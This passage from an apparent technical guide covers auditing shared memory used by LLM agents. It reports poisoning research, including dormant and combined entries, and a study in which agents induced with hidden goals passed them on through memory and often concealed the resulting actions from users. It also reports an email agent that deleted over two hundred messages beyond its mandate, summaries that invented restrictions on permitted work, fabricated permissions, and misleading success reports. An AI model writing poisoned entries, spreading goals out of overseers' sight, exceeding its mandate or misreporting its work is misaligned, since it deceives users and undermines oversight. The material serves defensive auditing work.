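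### Evidence that poison outgrows its first entry

Yang and colleagues also traced which entries carried the poison. They found the original poisoned entries by comparing the store before and after the first session. They called it *persistence* when a later session retrieved one of these entries, and *propagation* when it retrieved poison from an entry that the agent or the memory system had since created or rewritten.

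With A-MEM, 60.28% of the sessions that retrieved poison got only original entries, 8.01% got only propagated ones, and 31.71% got both. So about 40% of these sessions received at least one propagated entry, which would have remained after the originals were deleted. That share was 38% for Memora and between 18% and 23% for the other three systems. After the researchers used an automated search to make the poison more effective, the share rose by an average of 22 percentage points and reached 63% for A-MEM.

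This is direct evidence of derived spread, but it doesn't give the rewriting rate needed for the earlier calculation, which is the share of sessions that wrote a new poisoned entry. The percentages only describe what sessions retrieved. The benchmark may also understate propagation in some deployed systems, because it excluded retrieved memories from the record it passed to the store at the end of each session, to avoid copying them back. A system that saves whole transcripts would copy them.

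Other results suggest that poison has less effect in a store full of unrelated material. In one experiment, the agent's memory already held about 50 harmless conversations, and its tasks switched between kinds of work. Poison retrieval and task-level reach were lower for every memory system than on the same tasks without the conversations. With Letta, retrieval fell from 55.66% of later tasks to 7.94%, and the agent carried out the attacker's aim in none of them. But with Memora, the poison still affected 45.16% of runs. Tests that begin with an empty store may therefore overstate the risk to an established one, and how much they do so depends heavily on the memory system.

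### Entries that look harmless

In the accounting example, the entry is false in itself, so an auditor who knew the company's rules would recognise it. In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) also tested entries that are harder to recognise, including some that mislead only when an agent retrieves several of them together and others that have no effect until a particular kind of task comes up.

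Their benchmark has 1,227 cases, which they ran on ten models with three kinds of memory. Without poison, the models gave the correct response 94.40% of the time. With poison and no defences, the models gave the response the attacker wanted at the following rates.

| Source of harm | Responses that matched the attacker's aim |
|---|---|
| A single entry | 45.37% |
| Several entries in combination | 51.73% |
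| A dormant entry, once the right task came up | 76.72% |

The researchers always supplied the task that activated the dormant entries. That task might be rare in a real store, so the rate for dormant entries does not mean that they cause the most harm in practice. Combined entries often failed because the search did not return all the necessary parts.

The results mean that an auditor needs to do more than read entries one by one. A dormant entry may have a large direct reach but no visible effect until an agent starts on the accounts at the end of the month. A combination of entries may contain no single false statement to delete.

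To test whether poisoned entries caused responses that followed the attacker's aim, Gao and colleagues reran the same tasks with the poisoned entry removed from what the agent retrieved. The response became correct in 95.7% of cases for single entries and 92.2% for dormant ones. For entries that worked in combination, they removed all the relevant entries together, which corrected 88.9% of responses. An audit can use the same comparison to show whether an entry caused an action or was merely in the context. Because model outputs vary from run to run, auditors should run each version of the task several times.

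### Goals that agents pass on themselves

The false entries described so far came from outsiders. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) studied entries that an agent writes to further a goal its operator would not approve of. Current models don't generally pursue such goals, so the researchers used system prompts to make them do so. They tested 11 models in 20 scenarios, such as one in which an email agent rewrites messages that its user wanted sent unchanged.

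Each run had two sessions. The first agent had the induced goal but lacked the tool, permission or occasion to act on it. The second agent had a neutral prompt and an unrelated task, but was able to act on the goal. It received nothing from the first session except the stored memory. A run counted as a success only if the first agent recorded the goal and the second acted on it.

The second agent pursued the goal in 58% of runs when the first agent's prompt stated it explicitly, and in 18% when the prompt described only what the first agent valued. It never did so in control runs without either prompt. The researchers had used an automated search to find prompts that produced this behaviour, so the rates show what can happen when an agent already has such a goal, not how often ordinary agents would pass one on.

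The researchers then removed the memory tool but let files persist between sessions. The first agent wrote the goal to a file in 74% of sessions. The full sequence succeeded in 11% of runs, compared with 71% for the same 156 combinations of scenario and model when memory was available. Retrieval was the main obstacle, because the memory had loaded automatically, but the second agent had to find and open the file while working on something else.

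Das and colleagues also inserted up to 100 unrelated sessions between the two, in ten combinations of model and scenario. These sessions could add to the memory but not delete from it. In eight combinations the memory grew considerably, and in five of those the second agent's rate of acting on the goal stayed close to its maximum throughout.

In the other three, the goal lost its influence. In one, unrelated entries buried the note. In another, the first intervening session checked the instruction against its surroundings and flagged it as suspicious. In the third, the eleventh session wrote a warning that the note was hostile, and later sessions stopped following the note. Such a warning is also a derived entry, so an audit should count entries that repeat a false claim separately from those that correct it.

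An investigator can't rely on the affected agents' own reports. When the prompt had stated the goal explicitly and the second agent acted on it, that agent did not tell the user about the action in 53% of cases. Having a different model read the note doesn't guarantee safety either. In half the tested pairings of different models, the second model followed the first one's note at least as often as the first model followed its own.

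### One agent over time or several on one store

Most of these experiments follow one agent or a sequence of sessions over time. They are good evidence that entries can mislead later readers, but weaker evidence of how a claim spreads through a group of agents using the same store at the same time.

| Experiment | Who shares what | What it can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | One agent's successive sessions share a memory | Direct reach, and retrieval of derived entries |
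| Dash and colleagues | Two sessions of one agent share a memory | Writing and one later effect |
| Gao and colleagues | One agent's memory, which may include messages from other agents | Effect on a later task, and its cause |
| Das and colleagues | A first and a second agent share a memory or files, with up to 100 sessions between them | Whether a goal passes from one to the other |
| Papadopoulos and colleagues, paired meetings | Agents exchange messages and keep private files | Spread and change of content from agent to agent |
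| Papadopoulos and colleagues, coding team | Six agents share a workspace and can message one another | Adoption within a group |

Only the coding team in the table has several agents using one store at once. However, the first agent to carry the idea could spread it only by direct message, so the result does not isolate the effect of the files. Adoption was low when that agent could reach just one teammate, who then had to pass the idea to the rest. A store would remove the dependence on that teammate, since every agent with access could read the first entry directly.

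### Tracing a real entry

If the system recorded reads and writes, an auditor can measure both kinds of spread directly by tracing outwards from the false entry.

1. List every session that retrieved the entry. This is its direct reach.
2. Check what each of those sessions did. If the cause of an action is unclear, rerun the task in a copy of the system, with and without the entry.
3. Collect everything those sessions wrote after the retrieval, in every store they could write to. Sort it using the categories of Yang and colleagues: an exact copy, a reworded version, a fragment, or nothing from the original.
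4. Treat each entry that carries the claim as a new starting point, and repeat until a round finds no more.
5. Divide the number of sessions that wrote such an entry by the number that retrieved any version of the claim. This gives the rewriting rate. Multiplying it by the average number of sessions that retrieve each entry gives a rough value for R.

In the accounting example, the first round finds the payment procedure, and the second finds the sessions that followed it and anything they wrote. If 60 sessions retrieved some version of the claim and 3 of them wrote a new version, the rewriting rate is 5%. With an average of 12 readers per entry, R would be 0.6, and the claim would probably die out without intervention, though it might cause wrong payments in the meantime. But three cases are too few for a precise rate, and recent entries may still gain readers, so the true R could be above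 1.

As with the inboxes on the package cache, a match does not prove copying. If a second agent saved the claim from the help page without retrieving the first note, its entry is another original. It needs a separate trace because it has its own readers and descendants.

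## Detecting entries that go wrong without an attacker

Entries can mislead later readers even when nobody meant them to. *The decision was mine, except I never made it* (Ward, 2026) describes a case from a software project where agents keep documents for one another in a shared space. While reading one agent's reasoning, Philip Ward found a line very close to "Phil decided I need to do it this way." The agent was following a decision recorded in one of the shared documents, but Ward had never made that decision and wanted the opposite. He stopped the agent and told it so. It didn't know where the line had come from, and it corrected the document.

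Ward says this has happened a few times. He noticed only by chance, while reading, so he can't say how many cases he missed. He thinks an earlier agent made the decision up, which is plausible, but the entry could also have started as a guess, a proposal or a decision about something else.

### Lost conditions, guesses and aged facts

If an agent shortens "retry failed payments, except refunds" to "retry failed payments", the new entry looks as reliable as the old one, and readers can't tell that there was an exception. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) cites an email agent whose owner had told it to confirm before acting. In February 2026, it lost that instruction when its context was condensed, then deleted more than two hundred messages it had only been asked to review.

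General lessons can lose the conditions under which they apply, too. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), Zhang, Lin and colleagues had agents distil lessons from tasks in a simulated household. As lessons from one type of task piled up, agents did worse at a similar type, which differed in whether the agent had to clean an object before putting it away. Rewriting can also make a claim stronger. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates how a user's mild preference could grow stronger over several summaries until the agent acts against what the user wanted.

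A guess becomes a false fact when an agent saves it without the "might". In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) studied handoff summaries, which an agent writes when its context fills up so that a successor can continue from them. In one set of tasks, Chu found 64 summaries with restrictions that the task's record of what the agent was allowed to do did not support. In 46 of these, the agent's earlier reasoning had already connected the action with approval, often as a guess such as "Before publishing, I might need approval".

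The likely source was a vague line in the system prompt, "Some actions need approval." Chu replaced it with a sentence that required approval only for actions named in the rules or the user's request. The share of summaries with unsupported restrictions fell from 5.0% to 1.8%, and on new tasks from 1.8% to 0.3%. Agents still asked for the approvals they needed about as often as before. But these tasks spelled out every required approval. In a workplace that leaves some unwritten, the new sentence could discourage agents from asking when they should.

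Other entries are true when an agent writes them but become false before another agent reads them. In some of Cerruti and colleagues' tests, the model maintaining the memory tried to record that someone had withdrawn a permission, but the system rejected the malformed update, so the old permission stayed in force.

*STALE* (2026), a benchmark of 400 scenarios, found that models could recognise an outdated memory and still fail to apply the new information. They had particular trouble when one change made other entries obsolete. For example, if a team moves its database, a note about backups may also become wrong.

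### Agents working at the same time

Suppose two agents open the same list, each adds an item, and each saves the whole list. The second save erases the first agent's item, although neither agent meant to delete anything. Roitman notes that letting the last write win is simple but loses information. Keeping every write avoids that loss, but *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) warns that stores that only add entries gather duplicates, stale advice and contradictions.

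Agents that write to separate entries can still go wrong by reading each other's entries at the wrong moment. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case on a live computing cluster. Agent A had to repair every service running a faulty version of its software. Agent B had to set up a trial copy of one of those services, using whatever version the service was running.

A listed the services before the trial copy existed. B read the faulty version at 4.5 seconds and created the copy from it at 6.1 seconds. At 8.2 seconds, A repaired the three services on its list. Both agents reported success, but the trial copy still had the faulty software. A's final check listed the copy, but A judged it outside its task. If either agent had finished before the other started, the copy would have had the right version.

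In ten workloads where agents competed over the same state, uncoordinated agents passed only 13% of trials. The workloads were designed to produce conflicts, so ordinary work should fail less often. Even so, agents can honestly report success and be wrong. For each write, the auditor should check whether anything the agent had read changed before it wrote, then compare the final state with what the agents' tasks required.

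The right way to handle conflicting entries also depends on the type of conflict. *LatticeMind* (2026) separates credibility conflicts, in which one claim should replace another, from coordination conflicts, in which two sound proposals compete for the same resource. If two reports give contradictory addresses for a server, choosing one of them is right. But if two agents have each planned to use the server on Tuesday afternoon, deleting one plan hides the conflict without resolving it.

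Tools for finding such faults are immature. *Multi-Agent Systems Have a Distributed Systems Problem* (Meiklejohn, 2026) found that agent frameworks generally let agents change shared state without controlling simultaneous access. In the same month, *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* (2026) reported that nobody had formally defined consistency for shared agent memory. Ding and colleagues have since described a hierarchy by Khan (2026) as the first formal one.

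### Decisions nobody made

Ward's false entry was harder to challenge than an ordinary mistake because it had his name on it. He argues that agents question a stale or wrong line but defer to one that records a human's decision. He also thinks such entries arise naturally, because agents tend to describe joint work with phrases like "we decided" and "you approved".

Cerruti and colleagues tested how false permissions form and what happens afterwards. One model kept a memory of an organisation's changing permissions, and a second model acted on that memory alone. In one example, an approver let a buyer order lunches and coffee from a supplier, then narrowed the permission to lunches. Later, a purchasing record listed the supplier under "lunches and reception refreshments". The record could not grant permissions, but the first model added refreshments to the buyer's permission, so an order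 for them then looked approved.

When the memory contained a false permission for a request, the second model acted on it in 99.0% of trials, compared with 1 of 390 when the memory was corrected. A model can also mistake a log of past decisions for permission. When the second model's decisions were added to the history, the first model created 171 permission records that cited only those log lines, compared with 4 when the added lines had no content.

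These results don't test Ward's claim about names, because the second model had no other evidence to weigh against the memory. A direct test would run the same task with "Phil decided" and with "an earlier agent suggested" and compare how often the reader objects.

### The arithmetic of repeated rewriting

Suppose each rewrite of an entry preserves a particular detail with probability 0.98. The chance that the detail survives n rewrites is 0.98^n, and for 50 rewrites

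0.98^50 ≈ 0.36.

Half of such details are lost after about 34 rewrites. For a detail to have a 90% chance of surviving 50 rewrites, each rewrite would need a 99.8% chance of preserving it.

The formula assumes that rewrites are independent, so a surviving detail faces the same 2% risk each time, and that a lost detail never returns. In practice, some details are lost more easily than others. If half of them were never lost and the other half survived each rewrite with probability 0.96, the first rewrite would still preserve 98% on average, but about 56% would survive all 50. An agent that can consult the original text may also restore details that a summary dropped.

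Stored mistakes also make the loss worse. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) points out that they influence what an agent retrieves, and so what goes into the next summary. It predicts that errors will grow faster than the number of rewrites if the originals are gone.

Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, measured how many project constraints survive when a model repeatedly condenses a conversation. They put 20 unusual constraints, such as a limit of seven retries instead of the default three, into a simulated conversation of 88 turns. On average over five runs, 91% of the constraints survived one round of condensing, 62% survived two and 46% survived three. If each round had kept 91% of the remaining constraints, about 75% would have survived all three.

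The second round kept only 68% of what remained and the third 74%, even though each roughly halved the text while the first had cut it ninefold. Perhaps the first summary could mostly remove repetition, which left the later ones with little to cut except content. Three points are too few to establish the shape of the curve, but they show that one successful summary doesn't reliably predict another.

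Losing a constraint was also harder to notice than losing a fact. When Zahn and Chana asked about facts that a summary had dropped, the model replied that it didn't have the information. After losing constraints, it kept working confidently and violated them.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether rewriting lessons does harm even when the material is good. They took 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without any memory, gave it the correct solutions, and had it turn them into lessons. When it updated the lessons after every puzzle, its accuracy on the same puzzles fell to about 53% by the tenth round. When it wrote them from the whole set at once, its accuracy stayed at 100%.

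They then restricted what the model could do at each update, using a larger stream of puzzles.

| How the model updated its memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrote entries in place | 43.2% |
| Only added entries, with earlier ones visible | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted entries, without rewriting | 64.0% |
| Only added entries, with earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Kept the raw records | 76.6% |

Banning rewriting but allowing deletion added 20.8 points. In a store that only grew, hiding earlier entries from the model while it wrote new ones added 20.0 points, so reading old lessons while writing new ones seems about as harmful as rewriting them. This is direct evidence against independence, because earlier entries affected how well the model wrote later ones.

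### Mistakes that agents copy

An agent with a new task often searches the store for records of similar tasks, imitates what it finds, and saves its own result. If the record it imitated was wrong, the store may now hold two wrong records, and the next agent is more likely to find one of them.

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, call the first part of this cycle *experience-following*. The more closely a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the old output. They studied three agents, running mostly on GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer 2,392 questions about health records, one planned driving routes in 2,000 cases, and one identified network attacks in 1,200. Each began with 100 to 180 records in memory and then followed one of four rules for saving new ones. The table shows their success rates.

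| What the agent saved | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.89% | 40.53% | 60.25% |
| Everything | 13.04% | 32.48% | 60.00% |
| What a language model approved | 31.35% | 37.03% | 60.67% |
| What passed a check against the correct answer | 38.86% | 50.94% | 63.33% |

Saving everything was worse than saving nothing new, though only slightly for network attacks. To see how much of this came from stored errors, the researchers also ran the driving task with each saved result replaced by the correct one. The gap between this version and the ordinary one widened over time when the agent saved everything or saved only what a model approved. The strictest rule did best, but it required correct answers, which a working system usually doesn't have.

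Copying can mislead an auditor even if it doesn't raise the error rate. Suppose a store has 100 records, 10 of them wrong, and each of the next 1,000 tasks adds an exact copy of a randomly chosen record. On average, the wrong share stays at 10%, but there are now 110 wrong records, which look like far more evidence than the original 10. If agents also introduce errors into 5% of their copies of correct records, the wrong share rises to about 20%.

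Repetition can affect a memory even when no whole records are copied. Cerruti and colleagues varied how often a history restated a permission that was no longer valid. With no restatements, the memory allowed 0.5% of unauthorised requests. It allowed 17.5% with two restatements and 13.4% with four, so the extra repetition did not raise the rate further.

Newer models show the same decline. When Zhang and colleagues let GPT-5.5 manage its own memory, its accuracy peaked at 80% and then fell to 68%, below the 78% it achieved without memory. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 58% to 48%, which was still better than its 40% without memory.

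In all these experiments on drift and copying, only one agent or one chain of sessions used each memory. When several agents share a store, more of them can copy a mistake, but one of them may also recognize it as wrong. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is stronger.

### Compare entries with their sources

An auditor should start by sampling entries and opening the message, file or log behind each one. They should check that the source contains the claim, that the entry keeps the source's conditions, and that both are still true. If an entry credits a decision to a person, the auditor should find that person's approval or ask whether they gave it. Ward happened to make this check because he was the person named in the entry.

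Checking whether an entry cites the right people can remove valid entries and still miss errors. Cerruti and colleagues tried a filter that kept a permission only if everyone it cited had the authority to grant it. Unauthorised actions fell from 23.5% to 7.3%, but legitimate ones fell from 93.1% to 53.2%, partly because the filter deleted valid permissions that also cited a colleague without that authority. The memory still wrongly allowed 5.4% of unauthorised requests, because some entries cited an authorised person but misstated what that person had permitted or omitted a later withdrawal.

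Automated comparison has limits too. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* suggests using numerical representations of text to measure how far an entry's meaning has moved from an unchangeable log of raw observations. These representations can change very little when a number or name changes. When Zahn and Chana used them to search nearly identical facts, the top result was right only 20% of the time. Readers may also disagree. In a sample of 60 of Chu's summaries, a human reader and the AI readers agreed on 78%. Because they rarely found a fault, that is only modestly better than chance.

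This check misses faults in the source itself and entries that are no longer in the store. To find omissions, the auditor has to list the rules in the project's specification and look for each one in the store.

### Plant entries and read them again later

Zahn and Chana's 20 constraints are a good model for the next check. The auditor puts entries with known answers into a copy of the system, lets agents work, and reads the entries again after set numbers of rewrites. The answers should be unusual, because a model could guess a common one, such as "three retries", after the entry has lost it. Some entries should include exceptions, and the auditor should withdraw a few entries partway through to see whether the old versions remain.

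As well as reading the text, the auditor should set a task that depends on each planted entry, because *STALE* found that models can recognise a change without applying it. A test of 20 entries can also miss losses, since even if the true rate of loss were 14%, all 20 would survive about one time in twenty (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05).

Planted entries can reveal loss and distortion, but not claims that agents invent. They may last longer than real entries if they are unusually clear, or disappear sooner if agents have no use for them. A test that runs only one agent won't show conflicts between writers.

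### Run the same task with and without the memory

If agents do worse with the memory than without it, something in the store or in how they retrieve it is hurting them. Zhang and colleagues also recommend comparing a rewritten memory with the raw records behind it, to distinguish damage caused by rewriting from the effects of bad experience.

An overall score can hide a harmful entry among useful ones. In one shopping task, Zhang and colleagues raised the success rate by removing a single saved procedure that had led the agent to keep clicking through result pages instead of buying. The auditor should also remove suspect entries one at a time, as when testing for poisoned entries.

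Chu's replay test is a careful way to check whether a suspect entry changes what a successor agent does. Chu restored each task to the point where the successor took over, replaced the suspect sentences with neutral filler, and ran it four times. In two sets of replays, successors that read a false approval acted without permission in 24 of 120 runs. With the approval replaced, they did so in 7. Replacing other sentences instead gave 25, so the edit alone doesn't explain the drop. Chu combined the two sets after seeing the results, and a later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 of 48 runs.

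The main test found no clear effect for unsupported restrictions. Successors asked for confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the original summary and 119 with the restriction replaced, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.58). Most of these restrictions had followed a rejected request to act on the wrong target, such as a document with the wrong name. Removing the restriction still left the successor without the right target. When Chu wrote in the true permission, including the target, requests for confirmation fell to 43.

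So an entry can be false even if removing it changes nothing. The check also misses entries that the chosen tasks never use. It can miss the trial copy on Lyu and colleagues' cluster if the auditor scores the agents' reports instead of the state they leave behind.

### Look for many entries that rest on one source

Finally, the auditor should group entries by the original observation they come from, as far as the recorded sources allow, since copies add no evidence. An error in that observation would affect the whole group, so it is a good place to look first. Sharing a source isn't necessarily a fault, because forty notes may properly rely on the same specification. But a group that traces back to an agent's own log, like the 171 permissions in Cerruti and colleagues' test, needs outside confirmation.

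This check misses isolated mistakes and entries with no recorded source. It can also treat entries as independent when they share a hidden cause. In Chu's first set of tasks, 61 of the 64 unsupported restrictions came from three task templates. The restrictions appeared in separate runs, and no agent had copied another, but every system prompt contained the same vague sentence about approval.

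## Recording and sampling shared state so that it can be audited

An auditor tracing the false note about invoices needs to know which sessions retrieved it. If nobody recorded that at the time, the auditor can only guess from what the sessions did later, so operators have to decide what to record before anything goes wrong.

### Five questions and the records that answer them

| Question about an entry | Record that answers it | Problem if it is missing |
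|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it? | The writer's identity, down to the session, set by the system | Agents can use any name, or many agents can look like one |
| What did the writer base it on? | Links to sources and to earlier entries | Copies look like independent evidence |
| Who read it? | A log of reads, with the version each reader got | Any agent with access may have seen it |
| What did the readers do next? | A log of each session's actions and later writes | The auditor cannot tell exposure from harm |
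| What did the store contain at that moment? | Version history, including deletions, and snapshots | Only the latest state remains |

Agents shouldn't supply their own identity. On OpenAI's package cache, many agents used the same credentials and chose their own names, so the service's access records alone might not have been enough to tell them apart. Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues describe a safer arrangement in MemClaw, a memory service they built (*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, 2026). Its gateway looks up which agent a credential belongs to, attaches that identity to the request, and discards any identity the agent sent. Each record should also include the session and the model version, because one credential may cover hundreds of sessions.

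To record an entry's sources, the agent can cite what it relied on, or the program running it can list everything the session read before writing the entry. The citations may omit sources, and the list will include material that didn't influence the entry. An auditor who has both can check the citations first, then the rest of the list if the citations aren't enough.

Ding and colleagues propose recording each item's provenance, whether it may authorise actions, who may use it, whether anyone may revise it, and whether its effects can be reversed. They would also label each item as evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment, which helps an auditor decide what to review first.

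With a complete version history, an auditor can rebuild the store as it was at any moment. Periodic snapshots let the auditor check that history. Search results depend on the index and ranking at the time as well as the store's contents, so the read log has to record the results themselves. Some systems store a model's internal state as well as text. Lin and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model that reused such a state sometimes decided differently from one that processed the same visible text again. They recommend that such systems record what the state was built from and which model read it.

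### Why a write log is not enough

In the Tampere run of 31 October, for example, two agents with unrelated tasks both chose the key "eighth_term". These are the logged operations that involved it.

| Time | Agent | Operation | In a write log? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:24:15 | 1 | Writes 52 | Yes |
| 21:24:20 | 3 | Writes 77 | Yes |
| 21:24:50 | 0 | Lists the keys and sees the name | No |
| 21:24:53 | 1 | Reads 77 | No |
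| 21:24:58 | 3 | Reads 77 | No |
| 21:24:59 | 2 | Lists the keys and sees the name | No |
| 21:25:34 | 1 | Submits 52 | No |
| 21:25:35 | 3 | Submits 77 | No |

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the value 77, which was right for agent 3's task but wrong for the others', misled any agent. The write log shows only that agent 3 replaced 52 with 77, so any of the other three agents might have used it. The recorded reads narrow this down to agent 1, since agents 0 and 2 saw only the key's name. The submissions show that agent 1 ignored the value, so it misled no one.

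The log also has to record which version each reader got. If agent 1 had read the key at 21:24:18, it would have received its own 52. A snapshot from the end of the run would contain 77 and no sign that 52 had ever been there.

A write log can also look almost the same whether or not agents can read each other's work, as the Tampere comparison of shared and private stores showed. With a read log, a program can pick out cross-agent reads. Abrahamsson and colleagues suggest using these as a warning signal, excluding cases where an agent returns to a key it wrote itself. That exclusion makes sense for detecting coordination, but not for tracing contamination, because it would drop agent 1's read of 77, the only case in this run of an agent receiving a value that was wrong for its task.

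### Deciding which agents share what

Operators can also make an audit easier by limiting which agents share a store. According to the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), agent frameworks usually either share everything or give each agent its own store. Sharing everything is simple but leaks private information, while separate stores prevent agents from learning from one another. There are several options in between.

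| Design | Main advantage | What the auditor still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Separate stores | A bad entry cannot reach other agents through the store | Other routes, such as shared files |
| Namespaces, or named areas within a store | Agents stop overwriting each other by accident | Whether the system enforces the boundary on every read |
| Expiry | A bad entry has less time to gain readers | Whether the logs and old versions outlast the entry |
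| Role-based access | Agents see what their work requires | Outdated roles and shared credentials |
| Governed sharing, with rules applied at each write and read | Useful material can circulate under control | Whether every route applies the rules |

*Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) gives an example of role-based access. Owners control a workspace and its memory, stewards can edit its contents and task specifications, and viewers can query it or add their own data but can't change the original.

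The database company Neo4j warns in its documentation, *Cross-agent memory sharing*, that storing a field such as a namespace with an entry does not automatically restrict who can read the entry. One of Neo4j's search functions accepts a session identifier but does not use it to filter the results. Filtering a limited page of results afterwards can miss relevant entries and still doesn't create a security boundary. *AIM* (2026), a memory framework for several agents and users, applies its access rules inside the search index, so one user's private entries are never candidates in another user's search.

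### Permissions that follow each entry

*Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses provenance to decide who may read an entry. Each entry permanently records when it was created, which user it came from, which agents contributed, and which resources, such as databases, they used. The system also maps which agents each user may currently call and which resources each agent may currently use.

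When agent a serves user u at time t, it may retrieve entry m only if

A(m) ⊆ A(u, t) and R(m) ⊆ R(a, t).

A(m) is the set of agents that contributed to the entry, and A(u, t) is the set of agents the user may call. R(m) is the set of resources used to produce the entry, and R(a, t) is the set of resources the agent may use. The symbol ⊆ means everything in the first set must also be in the second.

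Suppose a finance agent writes an entry using the payroll database. A marketing agent without payroll access can't retrieve it, even for a user who is allowed to call the finance agent. If that user later loses access to the finance agent, they also lose access to the entry, because the system checks permissions at every read.

Entries derived from other entries could weaken this rule. The finance agent might later answer a question from memory, without opening the payroll database, and save the answer. Unless the new entry inherits the old one's sources, its record will not list the payroll database, and the marketing agent could retrieve the entry.

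Rezazadeh and colleagues tested the design in three simulated workplaces, with agents running on GPT-4o. In the first, five users shared everything and asked questions about 609 news articles. When half of the questions overlapped between users, shared memory reduced calls to the underlying databases by up to 61% compared with separate memories, with average accuracy above 0.90. In the second, four business roles had different permissions, and even partial sharing reduced calls. This test could not measure accuracy because the questions had no reference answers.

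In the third test, the researchers gradually gave five users access to five scientific collections and then withdrew it. Users reached only the agents and resources they were entitled to at the time. The test checked calls to agents and collections, but not whether the stored text revealed something it shouldn't. The system relied on a language model to remove sensitive details before saving an entry, and Rezazadeh and colleagues acknowledge that models can breach the policy.

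### Testing a live memory service

Margalit and colleagues' records are similar but also cover how entries change. The record of each write includes the writer, the content, who may see it, its place in time and its provenance. A search first finds entries close in meaning to the query. The service then removes those the reader may not see, resolves outdated versions, and adds provenance before returning the results.

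One test of MemClaw used 24 agents in four groups. One agent in each group saved two secrets, one for its group and one for itself. Agents then searched for secrets they weren't entitled to see, and 72 of 164 searches returned them. These searches used a key for the whole customer account and named the group only as a filter, so such a filter may protect little. In a separate test, 80 searches from outside a group found none of its entries, so the leak must depend on the details of the search.

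Direct reads, which fetch an entry by its identifier, had a different fault. An agent with its own credential and a low trust level could open another group's entry. The gateway identified the agent correctly, but the code for direct reads checked only that the agent and the entry belonged to the same customer. The operator fixed this the next day, and the service then refused all 36 such attempts. An auditor should therefore test search and direct reads separately, using the credentials that agents actually have.

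The provenance test went better. Margalit and colleagues created 50 chains of four entries, with each entry linked to the one before, and rebuilt every chain with the correct writers. But their test program supplied the links, so the result shows that the service preserves links and doesn't show whether working agents would provide them.

The last test wrote contradictory entries to the service, which checks for near-duplicates before saving an entry and for contradictions afterwards. "The service runs in region A" and "the service runs in region B" are almost the same text, so the duplicate check can reject a correction before the contradiction check runs. It rejected 206 of 400 writes, though partly because the test texts were repetitive. In the 90 trials where both conflicting writes were saved, the service always marked the older one as outdated. An auditor therefore needs a log that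 includes rejected writes, because the store may show no sign that an agent tried to correct a false entry.

These results come from the service's own developers, who used one customer account and did not compare MemClaw with another system.

### What sharing gains

Isolating agents would avoid many of these problems, but they would have to repeat one another's work. In *Learning to Share* (2026), several teams of agents worked in parallel, and a trained filter decided which intermediate results to put in a common memory. Average completion time fell by 8.4 minutes compared with the same system without the memory. On GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, accuracy rose by 5.6 percentage points with Qwen3-32B and by 1.2 with GPT-5.1. Filtering with a full language model gave higher accuracy than storing every result, but it took extra computation.

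Agents can also benefit from other agents' work without training together or coordinating. Kim, He and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory*, stored complete records of how agents carried out tasks in a simulated household and on websites. Later agents that retrieved these records did better and needed fewer steps.

Some shared workspaces produce useful audit records as a by-product. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park and colleagues, 2026), identical agents with no assigned roles work in one file system. An agent claims an approach by creating a numbered folder, using an operation that prevents two agents from claiming the same number. Agents post timestamped findings with reproducible evidence to an append-only log. A separate checking program scores their solutions, which helps agents decide whose approach to adopt. The log preserves what agents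 told one another, but an auditor would also need a record of who read each post.

In *CoAct* (2026), agents search and calculate independently and write short messages to a shared memory, but they choose together any action that alters a shared or external system. In mathematics, web research, financial analysis and user assistance, this method did better than single agents, parallel agents that didn't communicate, and agents that talked freely. The joint decision would also give an auditor a natural point at which to record what each agent had read before the action.

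Sharing more widely doesn't always help. *CoAct* found that adding agents beyond a small team sometimes brought no improvement. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), agents gained most from other users' experience when their own user had no relevant experience, and larger pools of memories did not necessarily improve results. A smaller, filtered store may therefore keep much of the benefit, and it would be easier to audit.

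### How many entries to check

People can rarely check every entry in a large store against its sources. Software teams already have this problem with code. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (Díaz, Gayoso and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by the company Faros AI on more than 10,000 developers. Teams that adopted AI tools merged 98% more code changes, but their review times rose by 91%.

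If a fraction p of the entries is bad, a random sample of n entries will include at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 1% of the entries in a shared store are bad, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95). If only one entry in 10,000 is bad, the chance falls to about 3% (1 − 0.9999^300 ≈ 0.03), and raising it to 95% in a very large store would take a sample of about 30,000. So if 300 random entries all turn out to be sound, the auditor can be fairly confident that less than 1% of the store is bad, but the sample could easily have missed a single harmful entry.

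If the store keeps a read log, the auditor can sample reads at random instead of entries, and check the entry that each read returned. This makes it easier to find bad entries that agents read often. Suppose a store holds 10,000 entries, and one bad entry accounted for 1,000 of the 100,000 reads that agents made last month. A random sample of 300 reads has about a 95% chance of including that entry, while a random sample of 300 entries has a 3% chance. Sampling reads also lets the auditor estimate how often agents received bad material, which is more useful than knowing what share of the entries are bad.

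This method can't find entries that nobody has read yet, including dormant ones that agents would read only during a particular task. An auditor could use 200 checks on reads and 100 on rarely read entries, which would lower the chance of finding the popular bad entry from 95% to 87%. Among the rarely read entries, the auditor should favour permissions, skills, and anything based on material from outside the organisation.

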